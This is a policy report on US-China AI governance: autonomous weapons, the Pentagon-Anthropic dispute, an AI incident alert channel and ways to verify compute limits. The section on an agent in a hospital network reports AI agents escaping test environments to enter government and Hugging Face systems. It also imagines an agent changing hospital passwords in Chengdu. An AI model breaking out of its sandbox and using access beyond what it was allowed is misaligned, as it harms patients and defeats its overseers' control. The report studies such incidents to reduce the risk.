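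If a weapon needs all five features to be unacceptable, hardly any would qualify. An army has no use for a machine that kills regardless of its target, since it would attack its own side. A manufacturer could also avoid the definition by adding an off switch. The gap between the two categories is large and includes some of the weapons that matter most in war. For example, a drone that recognises tanks reasonably well, attacks without human input and has lost its radio link falls outside the unacceptable category because it is not indiscriminate, and outside the acceptable one because nobody can suspend it.

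The American and Chinese positions treat radar-hunting munitions differently, but neither would stop an army from using them. China bought one such weapon, the Harpy, from Israel in the 1990s. It is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, and a new American version would need senior approval. China's definition of unacceptable weapons does not cover it because it attacks only radars.

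The American approach gives officials a published procedure that they can apply to real weapons, but the same officials decide what is "appropriate" and can change the rules. China supports a legal ban, but its definition would exempt nearly all its own weapons. It has published no equivalent of the American directive for the PLA. The PLA may well have internal rules, and its commanders, who work in a highly centralised system, may dislike autonomous weapons more than Americans do, but foreign governments cannot plan on that basis.

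### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 was largely about who may set limits on military AI. The Pentagon wanted to replace the exclusions in its contract for Claude, including the one for fully autonomous weapons, with "any lawful use."

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, not principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current frontier models were not reliable enough to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate the terms on which it made operational decisions.

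If the Pentagon did not want such weapons, the exclusion would have restricted it little, so it is hard to explain the length of the fight by weapons alone. The Pentagon's better argument was about authority, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and a commander cannot run a war if a supplier can withdraw its product over an ambiguous clause. Amodei's better argument was that the company that built the model was in a good position to know how it failed.

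"Any lawful use" was also a weaker limit than it sounded. American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons in general, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy the Pentagon can rewrite. A contract that allows everything lawful would therefore allow more if the Pentagon loosened the policy. OpenAI, which signed its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, tried to prevent this. Its contract says its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it.

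Anthropic went to court over its designation as a supply chain risk. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation. The litigation concerns how the government may treat a supplier and does not decide whether a model may control a weapon.

The dispute also affects how Bessent's statement looks to Chinese officials. In February the Pentagon refused to keep a written ban on using one model in fully autonomous weapons. In November Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The two positions are compatible if Washington objects only to private companies setting the limits. A Chinese official could reasonably ask which American rule now contains that commitment. Americans have at least as much reason to wonder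 about China, where no AI company is publicly known to have refused the PLA anything and the law requires companies to support state intelligence work.

### Turning the promise into rules

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants to extend the Lima statement to other nuclear powers and add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks of AI in nuclear systems. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, he thinks "red lines" acceptable to both governments will be essential.

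It would be difficult to add countries to the agreement and make it more detailed at the same time. Each government that joins can object to a sentence, so a text for five powers will probably be shorter and vaguer than one for two. Adding countries is worth more if the main danger is that another nuclear power will automate its launch system. But the hard cases suggest that the main danger is a false warning between the United States and China, because both governments already accept that a human must give the launch order. That favors a more detailed agreement between the two.

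Sun's red lines could follow the parts of human control. To cover who decides, the two governments could promise that no software will be able to issue a valid launch order. This should be fairly easy, since it only spells out what they said in Lima. To cover information, they could promise that people will check every AI-produced warning against a separate source before it reaches a leader. The second promise would reduce the risk from false alarms much more, but officers would have to reveal something about how their warning systems work to discuss it in detail.

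A required wait before launch would be the hardest rule to accept, because a country that plans to launch on warning cannot promise to wait. The United States keeps that option open, and China seems to be moving towards it. The two could still promise that people will always be able to stand down any nuclear system, which would rule out an automatic "Dead Hand" launch system. Verifying compliance with such rules is a separate problem.

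Conventional weapons need different rules, because armed forces already use far more AI in them and will not wait for a president to approve each shot. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese author each propose steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Asking which uses are acceptable is more promising than looking for one definition of control that fits everything from a ship's gun to a nuclear order. Washington and Beijing could start by listing the actions that count as "major", such as an attack on the other's territory, a crewed ship, or a satellite that warns of nuclear attack. They could then require a named commander to approve both the target and the operation for each action.

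The two militaries already hold yearly talks on safety at sea, where they could discuss some of this. According to China's Ministry of National Defense, their officers met for these talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while the presidents were in Shenzhen. They reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and settled the topics for their 2027 working groups. The ministry did not list those topics or mention AI. The rules date from 2014, when nearly every warship had a crew, so the officers could usefully add rules for what an uncrewed vessel may do when it meets a crewed one.

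The two sides could use the civilian dialogue to compare methods of keeping humans in control. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that Bessent, in his speech before Shenzhen, said he expected them to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Engineers could compare experiments on how often officers catch a wrong recommendation when they have 20 seconds, one minute or five minutes. The results would show how much time officers need for their approval to be a meaningful check, and each army could use them without trusting the other.

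The action plan that Trump and Xi agreed to draw up in Shenzhen is the most immediate test of Bessent's account. If the English and Chinese versions both say that humans must decide on major military operations, Beijing will have confirmed his account. If the plan repeats only that AI must remain under human control, the Lima statement will still be the only clear promise about military decisions that both governments have made.

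## Warning each other of AI incidents

Software from a country's territory can do damage abroad that nobody ordered, even if the government there keeps people in charge of all its weapons. The AI incident channel is for telling the other government about such an event before it draws its own conclusions. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the United States had proposed the channel and that China did not at first say whether it would accept.

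The channel is, as Lonergan argues, a confidence-building measure and not arms control, so it can change only what each government believes about the other. It can help when the danger comes from a mistaken belief, such as mistaking an accident for an attack, but not when an attack is deliberate.

Some officials and experts want to keep the aim that modest. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told a Brookings panel that arms control is the wrong framework for AI at this stage, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate (China Daily). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but has warned against letting it "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

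The Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian argues in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss") that the arrangement cannot rest on verbal promises, and that the two sides should settle what happens if one of them fails to report an incident. That would turn a voluntary measure into an obligation, and enforcing it would require proof that one side had hidden an incident.

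### Earlier hotlines and agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a message between Moscow and Washington could take half a day to arrive and be translated. The hotline that opened the next year used teleprinters rather than telephones, and the printed text gave each side time to read carefully before answering. According to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), the two governments later used it dozens of times.

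One of those occasions resembled the situations the AI channel is meant for. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. Both governments badly wanted to avoid fighting each other, and Soviet ships in the area could check where the aircraft went.

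The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with American and Soviet crews who harassed each other, sometimes to the point of collision. It banned mock attacks, in which a ship aimed its guns or missiles at the other side's vessels, and set common signals for manoeuvres, but it didn't limit either fleet. Its rules covered things a captain could see from the bridge, and both navies had sailors at risk. Naval officers from the two sides met privately every year to review complaints, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

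The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, handle more routine business. They work around the clock and mostly send notices that arms control agreements require, such as advance word of a missile test. Under New START alone, the two countries exchanged about 25,000 notices in twelve years, nearly six a day. Staff who handle that many messages know that the line works and what a normal message looks like. But treaties required those messages, and the AI channel has no such treaty behind it.

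Washington and Beijing have had a presidential line since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry left a call from the American ambassador unanswered for 12 hours. People often describe this as China ignoring a military hotline, but the defence link did not exist yet. In 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing did refuse a call on the defence link from Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, and said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for talking.

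The same link worked in the autumn of 2020, when General Mark Milley assured his Chinese counterpart that Trump was not about to start a crisis before the election. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* suggests that Beijing answers only when it fears that a situation could escalate. This explanation fits both cases but is hard to test, because outsiders mostly infer what Beijing feared from whether it answered.

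Refusing a call is also a way to protest. Wang Xue of Nanjing University, quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, writes that China does this deliberately to show resolve and exert pressure. Freeman and McFarland add that Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", because American pilots may fly closer to China's coast if a phone call can defuse a collision. In 2021 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2021), made a similar complaint about a country that asks for a hotline while it builds up its forces in the region.

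The complaint about speeders applies less to civilian AI, because no AI company wants its agent to escape, whereas the United States does want to fly patrols near China. China would also lose more by ignoring a warning about an AI incident. Austin could have told Beijing little about the balloon that it did not already know, but a warning about a runaway agent could contain information that Chinese engineers need to stop it. China might therefore read such a warning even when it is refusing to talk.

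### What the governments have left open

Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Someone involved on the Chinese side, cited by Yuyuan Tantian, said that time was short in September and that the two sides would take up specifics in November. In his interview after Shenzhen, as reported by AsiaOne, Bessent discussed chips and military decisions but not the channel. Neither government has announced that the channel is operating.

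Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, propose staffing the channel with civilian agencies. The State Department would lead for the United States, since it already hosts the American end of the nuclear centre, and CAISI would supply technical knowledge and contacts with AI companies. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator. Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University instead wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents.

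Military officers could act faster than diplomats if an incident involved a weapon's software, but a civilian office would be more likely to stay open during a dispute. A civilian office would also suit most incidents that AI companies could cause, so it is the better place to start, provided that its staff can reach the defence ministry at night. Leaving the line with the Treasury would keep it close to the president but make it depend on the trade truce.

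An AI incident is hard to define. The OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026) distinguishes AI incidents, which have caused harm, from AI hazards, which plausibly could. Karson and Koh count only events that endanger life or property in a way that needs an urgent, large-scale response. Their definition would exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, and attacks that one state has clearly ordered against the other.

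A low threshold for reporting incidents would overload the channel. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?") cites a Stanford count of 362 AI incidents in 2025 and a British count of 306 cases of AI slipping out of control in July 2026 alone. Reporting every case would mean about one message a day by the first count and about ten by the second. The United States first proposed to cover incidents that threaten national security, but Huxiu notes that the two sides have not settled who decides what is a serious threat. China is unlikely to accept a definition that only the United States can apply.

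A high bar for warnings could also exclude near misses. Huxiu retells a CNN report, based on four sources, about one in the spring of 2026. An American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the case.

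Under Karson and Koh's definition, Washington would probably not have to report this, since nobody was hurt and the operation was military. But Beijing would surely want to know, perhaps more than about most hacked servers. The Pentagon would be unlikely to volunteer the story under any definition, because doing so would reveal whom it was watching and how. Because CNN published its report two days before the New York talks, Huxiu suggests that the scare led to the channel. Neither government has made that connection, and Bessent had been discussing an AI protocol with China since May.

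A government can warn the other of an incident at once, with incomplete facts, or wait until it is sure. The defence telephone link is too slow for immediate warnings because a call requires 48 hours' notice. Suppose silence about a real incident would do a government 20 times as much harm as the embarrassment and lost secrets from an unnecessary warning. It should then send a warning whenever the chance that the incident is real exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Many of these warnings would be false alarms, so the sender should state in each one how sure it is.

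The receiver could just acknowledge the message, or it could also pass the details to whoever is under attack, ask questions, or hold off any retaliation for an agreed number of hours. A promise to wait would make the channel far more valuable, but a real attacker could use it to delay retaliation. Acknowledgement and technical questions are a realistic minimum. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would add a review after each incident, as part of a standing dialogue modelled on the two countries' talks on safety at sea.

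The two sides also need to use the channel between emergencies. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests "selective sharing", in which they begin with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. These exchanges would disclose little, but they would give the staff practice and show which terms the two sides understand differently. They could also expose practical problems before an emergency, such as a night shift in one capital that has no translator.

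### An agent in a hospital network

Several AI agents left their test environments in 2026. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model accessed individual patient records. Huxiu also mentions that an agent attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) notes that some of the year's breaches became known only months later, and some only because companies reported themselves.

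A worse incident could begin at 5 p.m. in California, when it is 9 a.m. the next day in China. An American company starts testing whether an agent can break into a mock office network, and its staff go home for the night. An engineer has left a route to the internet open by mistake. While searching for passwords, the agent gets into the systems of a firm that runs the records of nine hospitals in Chengdu, and changes the passwords it finds. Doctors can no longer see test results, and ambulances start taking patients elsewhere.

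The hospitals detect the problem within minutes but don't know what caused it. The company's staff, who could explain it, don't notice until 8 a.m. their time, which is midnight in Chengdu and 15 hours after the records went down.

By then Chinese investigators have traced the intrusion to rented servers in Oregon. A criminal, an American spy agency or a runaway AI agent could have used those servers, and each might have left the same traces. The company's logs show the agent's instructions and when it left the test. Without those logs, officials in Beijing have to guess at the cause, and an attack on hospitals from American soil looks hostile.

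The company's lawyers might prefer to wait until they know how much the company will have to pay. Suppose it calls CAISI at 10 a.m. anyway. Officials are only about 60 per cent sure that the agent caused the outage, but a warning is worthwhile at anything above 5 per cent. If the Treasury, the State Department and the Pentagon all have to approve the message, it might not go out until evening. A duty officer with standing permission to send a first notice could send it within half an hour.

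Under Jiang's proposal, a government could use that notice to explain strange activity by its AI as an accident, as something nobody had approved, or as a case it was still looking into. The last is the most useful on the first day, because the sender does not have to claim more than it knows. The notice should also include the time the company shut the agent down, the internet addresses the agent used, the accounts it changed, and the time of the next message.

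The notice can leave out how the model works and how the testers got it to hack so well. The flaw that let the agent in is harder to handle, because the hospitals need to know about it, but Chinese intelligence could use it against American networks that run the same software. The company could reduce this risk by telling the software's maker at the same time, so that a fix is under way before anyone can make much use of the flaw.

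It is past 2 a.m. in Beijing, and the officer on duty has no authority to discuss anything with Americans. Freeman and McFarland describe a suggestion by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl that solves part of this problem, a text-only line that lets the receiver confirm that a message has arrived without formally replying. The officer presses a key to confirm receipt and forwards the addresses to Chengdu, where engineers block them and begin restoring accounts. The hospitals recover sooner even if Beijing never replies, and China's foreign ministry can still protest and demand compensation later through ordinary diplomats.

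If a Chinese company's AI agent shut down hospitals in Ohio, the hardest part of warning the United States would be getting approval to do it. According to Freeman and McFarland, nobody in the Chinese system wants to contact the United States until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. A pre-approved form with blanks for the time, place and addresses would therefore help Beijing even more than Washington.

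### False messages and late ones

A government could attack a power grid and then use a warning channel to call it an accident. The Washington Times (2020) reported that some American officials and specialists feared a crisis line with China could become a tool of attack or deception. A government that receives a message therefore has to judge how much to believe it.

Suppose the Chinese government at first thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. The table shows how likely the intrusion is to be an accident after a notice arrives, or after a day passes without a notice.

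| Accidents the sender reports | Attacks it falsely reports as accidents | Chance of an accident after a notice | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| 45% | 5% | 90% | 37% |

The second row shows why a notice should include details that the receiver can check. An attacker who has to hand over working addresses and account names gives up much of the attack, so fewer attackers would send a false notice. Each government should therefore ignore unsupported assurances on the channel and respond to information that its own engineers can test within the hour.

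Without a channel, Beijing can learn very little from Washington's silence. Once Washington has promised to report accidents, a day of silence makes the outage look much more like an attack, which is dangerous if Washington is silent only because the company has not called yet. The third row shows that if the government hears about only half of the accidents in time, the chance that the outage was an accident is still more than one in three after a day of silence. Chinese officials would therefore need to know how reliably American companies report accidents to Washington in time, and American officials would need to know the same about Chinese companies and Beijing.

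Companies matter more here than they did to the nuclear centres, because a government knows when it is about to launch a missile but may be the last to learn that an AI agent has escaped. Al-Sayed argues that copying the nuclear centres is pointless unless the state also regulates AI companies, and notes that the US government only encourages them to share models with it. Karson and Koh agree that domestic reporting is weak in both countries, but they would set up the channel now because building a full reporting system could take too long.

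Karson and Koh are right about the order, since an imperfect line can still carry the warnings that do reach the government, but Al-Sayed has identified the largest gap. A rule requiring companies to report incidents to their own government within a few hours would probably improve the channel more than anything Bessent and He Lifeng could add to it, and either country could adopt one without the other's permission. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out that private involvement also has an advantage, because companies' standards and testing practices are partly public and governments can refer to them in an agreement more easily than to secret programmes.

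Warnings also reveal weaknesses. An honest notice from Washington would show that an American company had lost control of a model, and a frank reply from Beijing would show which Chinese systems failed and how long repairs took. The country receiving the warning can reveal less by reporting only what the sender needs to stop the damage. The sender cannot hide much, but the loss of control may become known anyway if hundreds of doctors are having to use paper records and investigators have already found the servers.

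### When autonomous weapons meet

A civilian channel would be little use for the uncrewed vessel in the Taiwan Strait, because its mistake plays out in minutes. For such cases, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). It would adapt the 1972 rules for warships to encounters between autonomous military systems, especially at sea and in the air. They wanted to reduce accidents and doubts about whether anyone had intended what a machine did.

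In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, the kind of encounter that such an agreement might cover. The ship's crew acknowledged radio messages asking for the drone back, then ignored them, and neither side apparently used the defence telephone link. An agreement could settle in advance whether a navy may pick up the other's drone, how a drone should identify itself, and whom to call about a lost one.

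Rules for software have to be more exact than rules for sailors. The 1972 agreement could require captains to keep well clear and leave the distance to their judgement, but a programmer needs a specific figure. The two navies might agree that an uncrewed vessel stays at least 500 metres from any crewed ship, never points a weapon at one, and shows a particular light when nobody is controlling it remotely. Each side could see whether the other's vessels followed these rules without inspecting their code.

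An exact rule is also easier to exploit. If Chinese captains know that an American vessel will always turn away at 500 metres, they can force it out of an area by sailing at it, and American captains could do the same to Chinese vessels. A navy might accept being pushed back this way on an ordinary patrol, but not during a blockade of Taiwan. The agreement would therefore work best in peacetime, when an accident is most likely to surprise everyone and both navies can still accept giving way.

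Horowitz and Scharre's other proposals include marking autonomous systems and keeping them out of certain areas. Off-limits areas would be harder for an opponent to exploit than a rule requiring the systems to turn away. If neither side sent armed autonomous vessels within a few miles of the other's missile submarine bases, for example, a navigation error there would be less likely to look like the start of an attack on nuclear forces.

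## Checking whether promises are kept

If two navies agreed to keep uncrewed vessels 500 metres away from crewed ships, sailors on either side could measure the distance by radar, but they could not see whether an officer had approved a vessel's shot or the software had fired automatically. Most promises about AI are hard to check for the same reason: they concern events inside a computer or a command post.

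*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines *verification* as any process by which the states in an agreement can assess one another's compliance. Trust is a willingness to rely on a promise without such a check. Transparency is openness about one's own conduct. The Pentagon is transparent when it publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, but Chinese officials cannot tell from the text whether US officers follow it.

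Spies and satellites can help with verification by revealing violations. But spies also collect much that no agreement covers, and a government often cannot show their evidence to anyone else. In cooperative verification, the state under inspection helps prove its own compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats enforcement, such as sanctions after a violation is found, as a separate step from verification.

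### Missiles and software

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched crews destroy the missiles and kept a permanent watch outside a missile plant in each country. Missiles are metres long and can't be restored once crushed or burned. Even so, Secretary of State George Shultz testified that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification".

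An armed drone that waits for an officer's approval before firing can look exactly like one that doesn't. The difference may be a single setting, which technicians could change in minutes after inspectors leave. Inspectors who read the drone's code would learn what it does that day, but they might also learn how to fool it. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that proves compliance can make a state less safe.

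Data centres are more like missile factories. They stay in one place, use a great deal of electricity and contain thousands of expensive chips. Harack and colleagues think states cannot verify compliance with rules for computing in data centres today but could after five years of serious work. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period.

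### Four promises compared

| Promise | What a rival could observe | How to cheat | What an inspection might expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models before release | The released model and any published test results | Test one version and release another, or keep the dangerous model for internal use | Model weights, test questions, ways of getting a model to show dangerous skills |
| Limit large training runs | Chip sales, buildings, cooling equipment, power use | Hide a data centre, split a run among several sites, or declare false work | Training methods and data, customers' secrets |
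| Keep AI out of nuclear release | Published doctrine, launch drills | Let software generate the order that human crews obey | Weak points in nuclear command and control |
| Have a human approve each strike | Exercises, approval logs | Change the software later, or approve everything the software suggests | Target lists, speed of attack, ways to deceive the weapon |

Governments can already check part of the promise on testing. They can download a rival's open-weight model, or pay for access to a closed one, and test it themselves, as CAISI has done with Chinese models. These tests can show whether a released model is dangerous, but not whether the company tested it before release. They also don't cover models the company keeps to itself. A limit on training would cover those models, but checking compliance properly requires access to the other country's data centres.

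Inspectors could perhaps confirm that two officers must act together to launch a missile. But to confirm that the officers' order didn't come from a computer, inspectors would have to trace it back through the whole command system, and no nuclear power is likely to let a rival do that.

Human approval of strikes is the hardest promise to check, because armed forces carry out so many strikes and update their software so often. Checking a single event after something has gone wrong may be easier. Harack and colleagues describe *cryptographic commitments*, which are short strings calculated from files. A string reveals nothing useful about the file's contents, but it no longer matches the file if anyone alters it. A navy could send its rival a string for each day's weapon log. After an accident, it could release that day's log and prove that nobody had changed it since the string was sent. The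 navy would then find it harder to invent a cover story afterwards, although it could still have recorded a false approval at the time.

### How to check a training limit

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of large-scale AI work into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a company did the computing it declared, that the work followed the rules, that its known data centres did no other substantial computing, and that it has no hidden data centres. A cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so excellent checks on declared work achieve little if a state can hide a large data centre.

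#### Counting chips

Inspectors would record AI chips as they left the factory and then check the location and owner of random samples until the chips were destroyed. The International Atomic Energy Agency tracks uranium in a similar way. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews each of the agency's tools for lessons that AI inspectors could use.

Advanced AI chips are easier to count because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for leading AI chips currently infeasible.

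Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal its location, and Epoch AI's survey of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

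Satellites can help find large data centres. A data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a fairly small building. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 such chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

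The small sites matter more when the limit is lower. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 of them reach 10²⁵ in about a month but need eight years to reach 10²⁷. Satellites are therefore much better suited to enforcing the highest limit. Limits will have to fall over time, because better algorithms allow a smaller run to produce an equally dangerous model.

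A state could also hide a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden data centre with as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁷ operations in under ten months. Teague (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considers whether heat, sound or images would reveal one under the sea. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build underwater data centres, so a state might have to involve outsiders who could reveal the project.

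#### Monitoring data centres

At known sites, inspectors could attach devices that copy some of the data passing between chips or measure how much power the chips use. Inspectors could store only samples of the data, since a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.

The power readings help inspectors account for the chips' time. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared work should have taken only 6 million, the company would have to explain the remaining 1.2 million, enough to keep about 1,700 chips busy all month. In practice the sums are much less exact, because a chip's useful output can range from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of its capacity, and a company can exaggerate how much computing its declared work required, so a small secret project could fit within the margin of error.

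*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a group of AI computers and the outside world instead of tapping each chip. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The method provides evidence only about known computers, so finding hidden ones requires other tools.

#### Reports from the chips

AI chips could also keep records of their work. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. For each job, that software would record which program, model and data the chip used, then sign the record with a secret key that the chip's owner could not read. The chip would also keep a count of its records, so inspectors would notice if the owner deleted one.

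This would give inspectors the most precise information, but they would have to trust the chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. Americans would have similar doubts about chips from Huawei. Hardware security also fails fairly often. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke an Intel security module in 2020 using a laptop. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

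#### Running samples again

Inspectors can test a company's account of how it trained a model by repeating small parts of the work:

1. During training, the company regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, and gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment to it.
2. After training, the company declares its program and data, and the inspectors pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
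3. A computer that both sides trust starts from the earlier checkpoint in each pair and repeats the training up to the later one.
4. The inspectors compare the result with the company's checkpoint, allowing for small random differences between chips.

Harack and colleagues suggest running the test in a neutral data centre that both states build and guard. Neither state could read the other's data there, and only the result would leave the building.

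If 5 per cent of the declared segments are false, checking 60 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. But a cheat could join parts of two genuine training runs, so that only the segment with the join is false. If there are 1,000 segments, 60 checks have a 6 per cent chance of finding it. Inspectors would also need a test that takes little enough computing power to run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's weights. Researchers have tested such defences only in limited experiments.

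### What is ready and what is not

No AI agreement between Washington and Beijing provides for any of these checks. Satellites and spies are available now, and governments could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes fairly quickly. Some AI chips already have features for running a test without revealing the model or the questions, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions of these features.

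The neutral data centre, complete on-chip records and a reliable way to analyse intercepted data are still designs. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install separate monitoring devices after as little as several months of focused work, while new chip features would take years to spread. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes leaders strongly support cooperation, and that support may be harder to secure than the technology is to build.

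Enforcing American export controls could provide some practice in verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections of data centres as relatively established, and audits of how much computing power cloud companies supply to customers as new. Both would help the United States enforce its November rule on rented chips, and the paper suggests that governments could later adapt such methods for an AI agreement. But China may be reluctant to accept inspection tools that the United States first used to restrict Chinese companies.

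Whistleblowers could reveal violations without any new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. If a government picked 20 loyal engineers instead, the chance would be at most 18 per cent. Anyone who told foreign inspectors about a secret state project would also risk prison. AI agents may also reduce the number of people such a project needs, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

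### The odds of catching a cheat

If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a hidden data centre, and the monthly checks are independent, they have about a 72 per cent chance of finding it within a year (1 − 0.9¹²). That might deter a government that expects severe penalties. But a secret training run could finish in three months, when the chance of discovery would have reached only 27 per cent. Inspectors could close the data centre afterwards, but copies of the model might already be elsewhere.

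Repeated checks are often not independent. If satellites miss a site in January because it is inside a mountain, they will probably miss it in February too. In the extreme case, if a method can detect one hidden site in ten and will never detect the others, a year of checks still has only a 10 per cent chance of finding the site. Using different methods helps more than repeating one. Three methods that each had an independent 10 per cent chance every month would find the site within a year about 98 per cent of the time.

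More checks also produce more false accusations. If an honest state has a 1 per cent chance of arousing suspicion each month, it has an 11 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a year. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requesting clarification and conducting a focused investigation before imposing any penalty.

### Research that rivals can share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four dangers of joint research. Such research could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to commit sabotage. They judge work on verification methods and on shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, to be less risky than sharing computers or methods for testing models. Shared computers can be used to train dangerous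 models as well as safe ones, and sharing test methods risks the leaks discussed earlier.

A government that takes part in verification research could secretly leave a way around an inspection tool it helps to design. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. American and Chinese engineers could, for example, try to fake the training record of a small public model and see whether sample checks detected the fake. Neither side would have to reveal a valuable model.

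There are Cold War precedents. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, which were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. This let both governments try out the measurements before they had to rely on them under a 1974 treaty limiting the size of such tests, which came into force in 1990.

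### Promises that nobody can check

Harack and colleagues argue that an agreement is unlikely to affect states much if they cannot detect violations. The 1972 ban on biological weapons supports their argument, since it had no inspection system and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. In September 2025 Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

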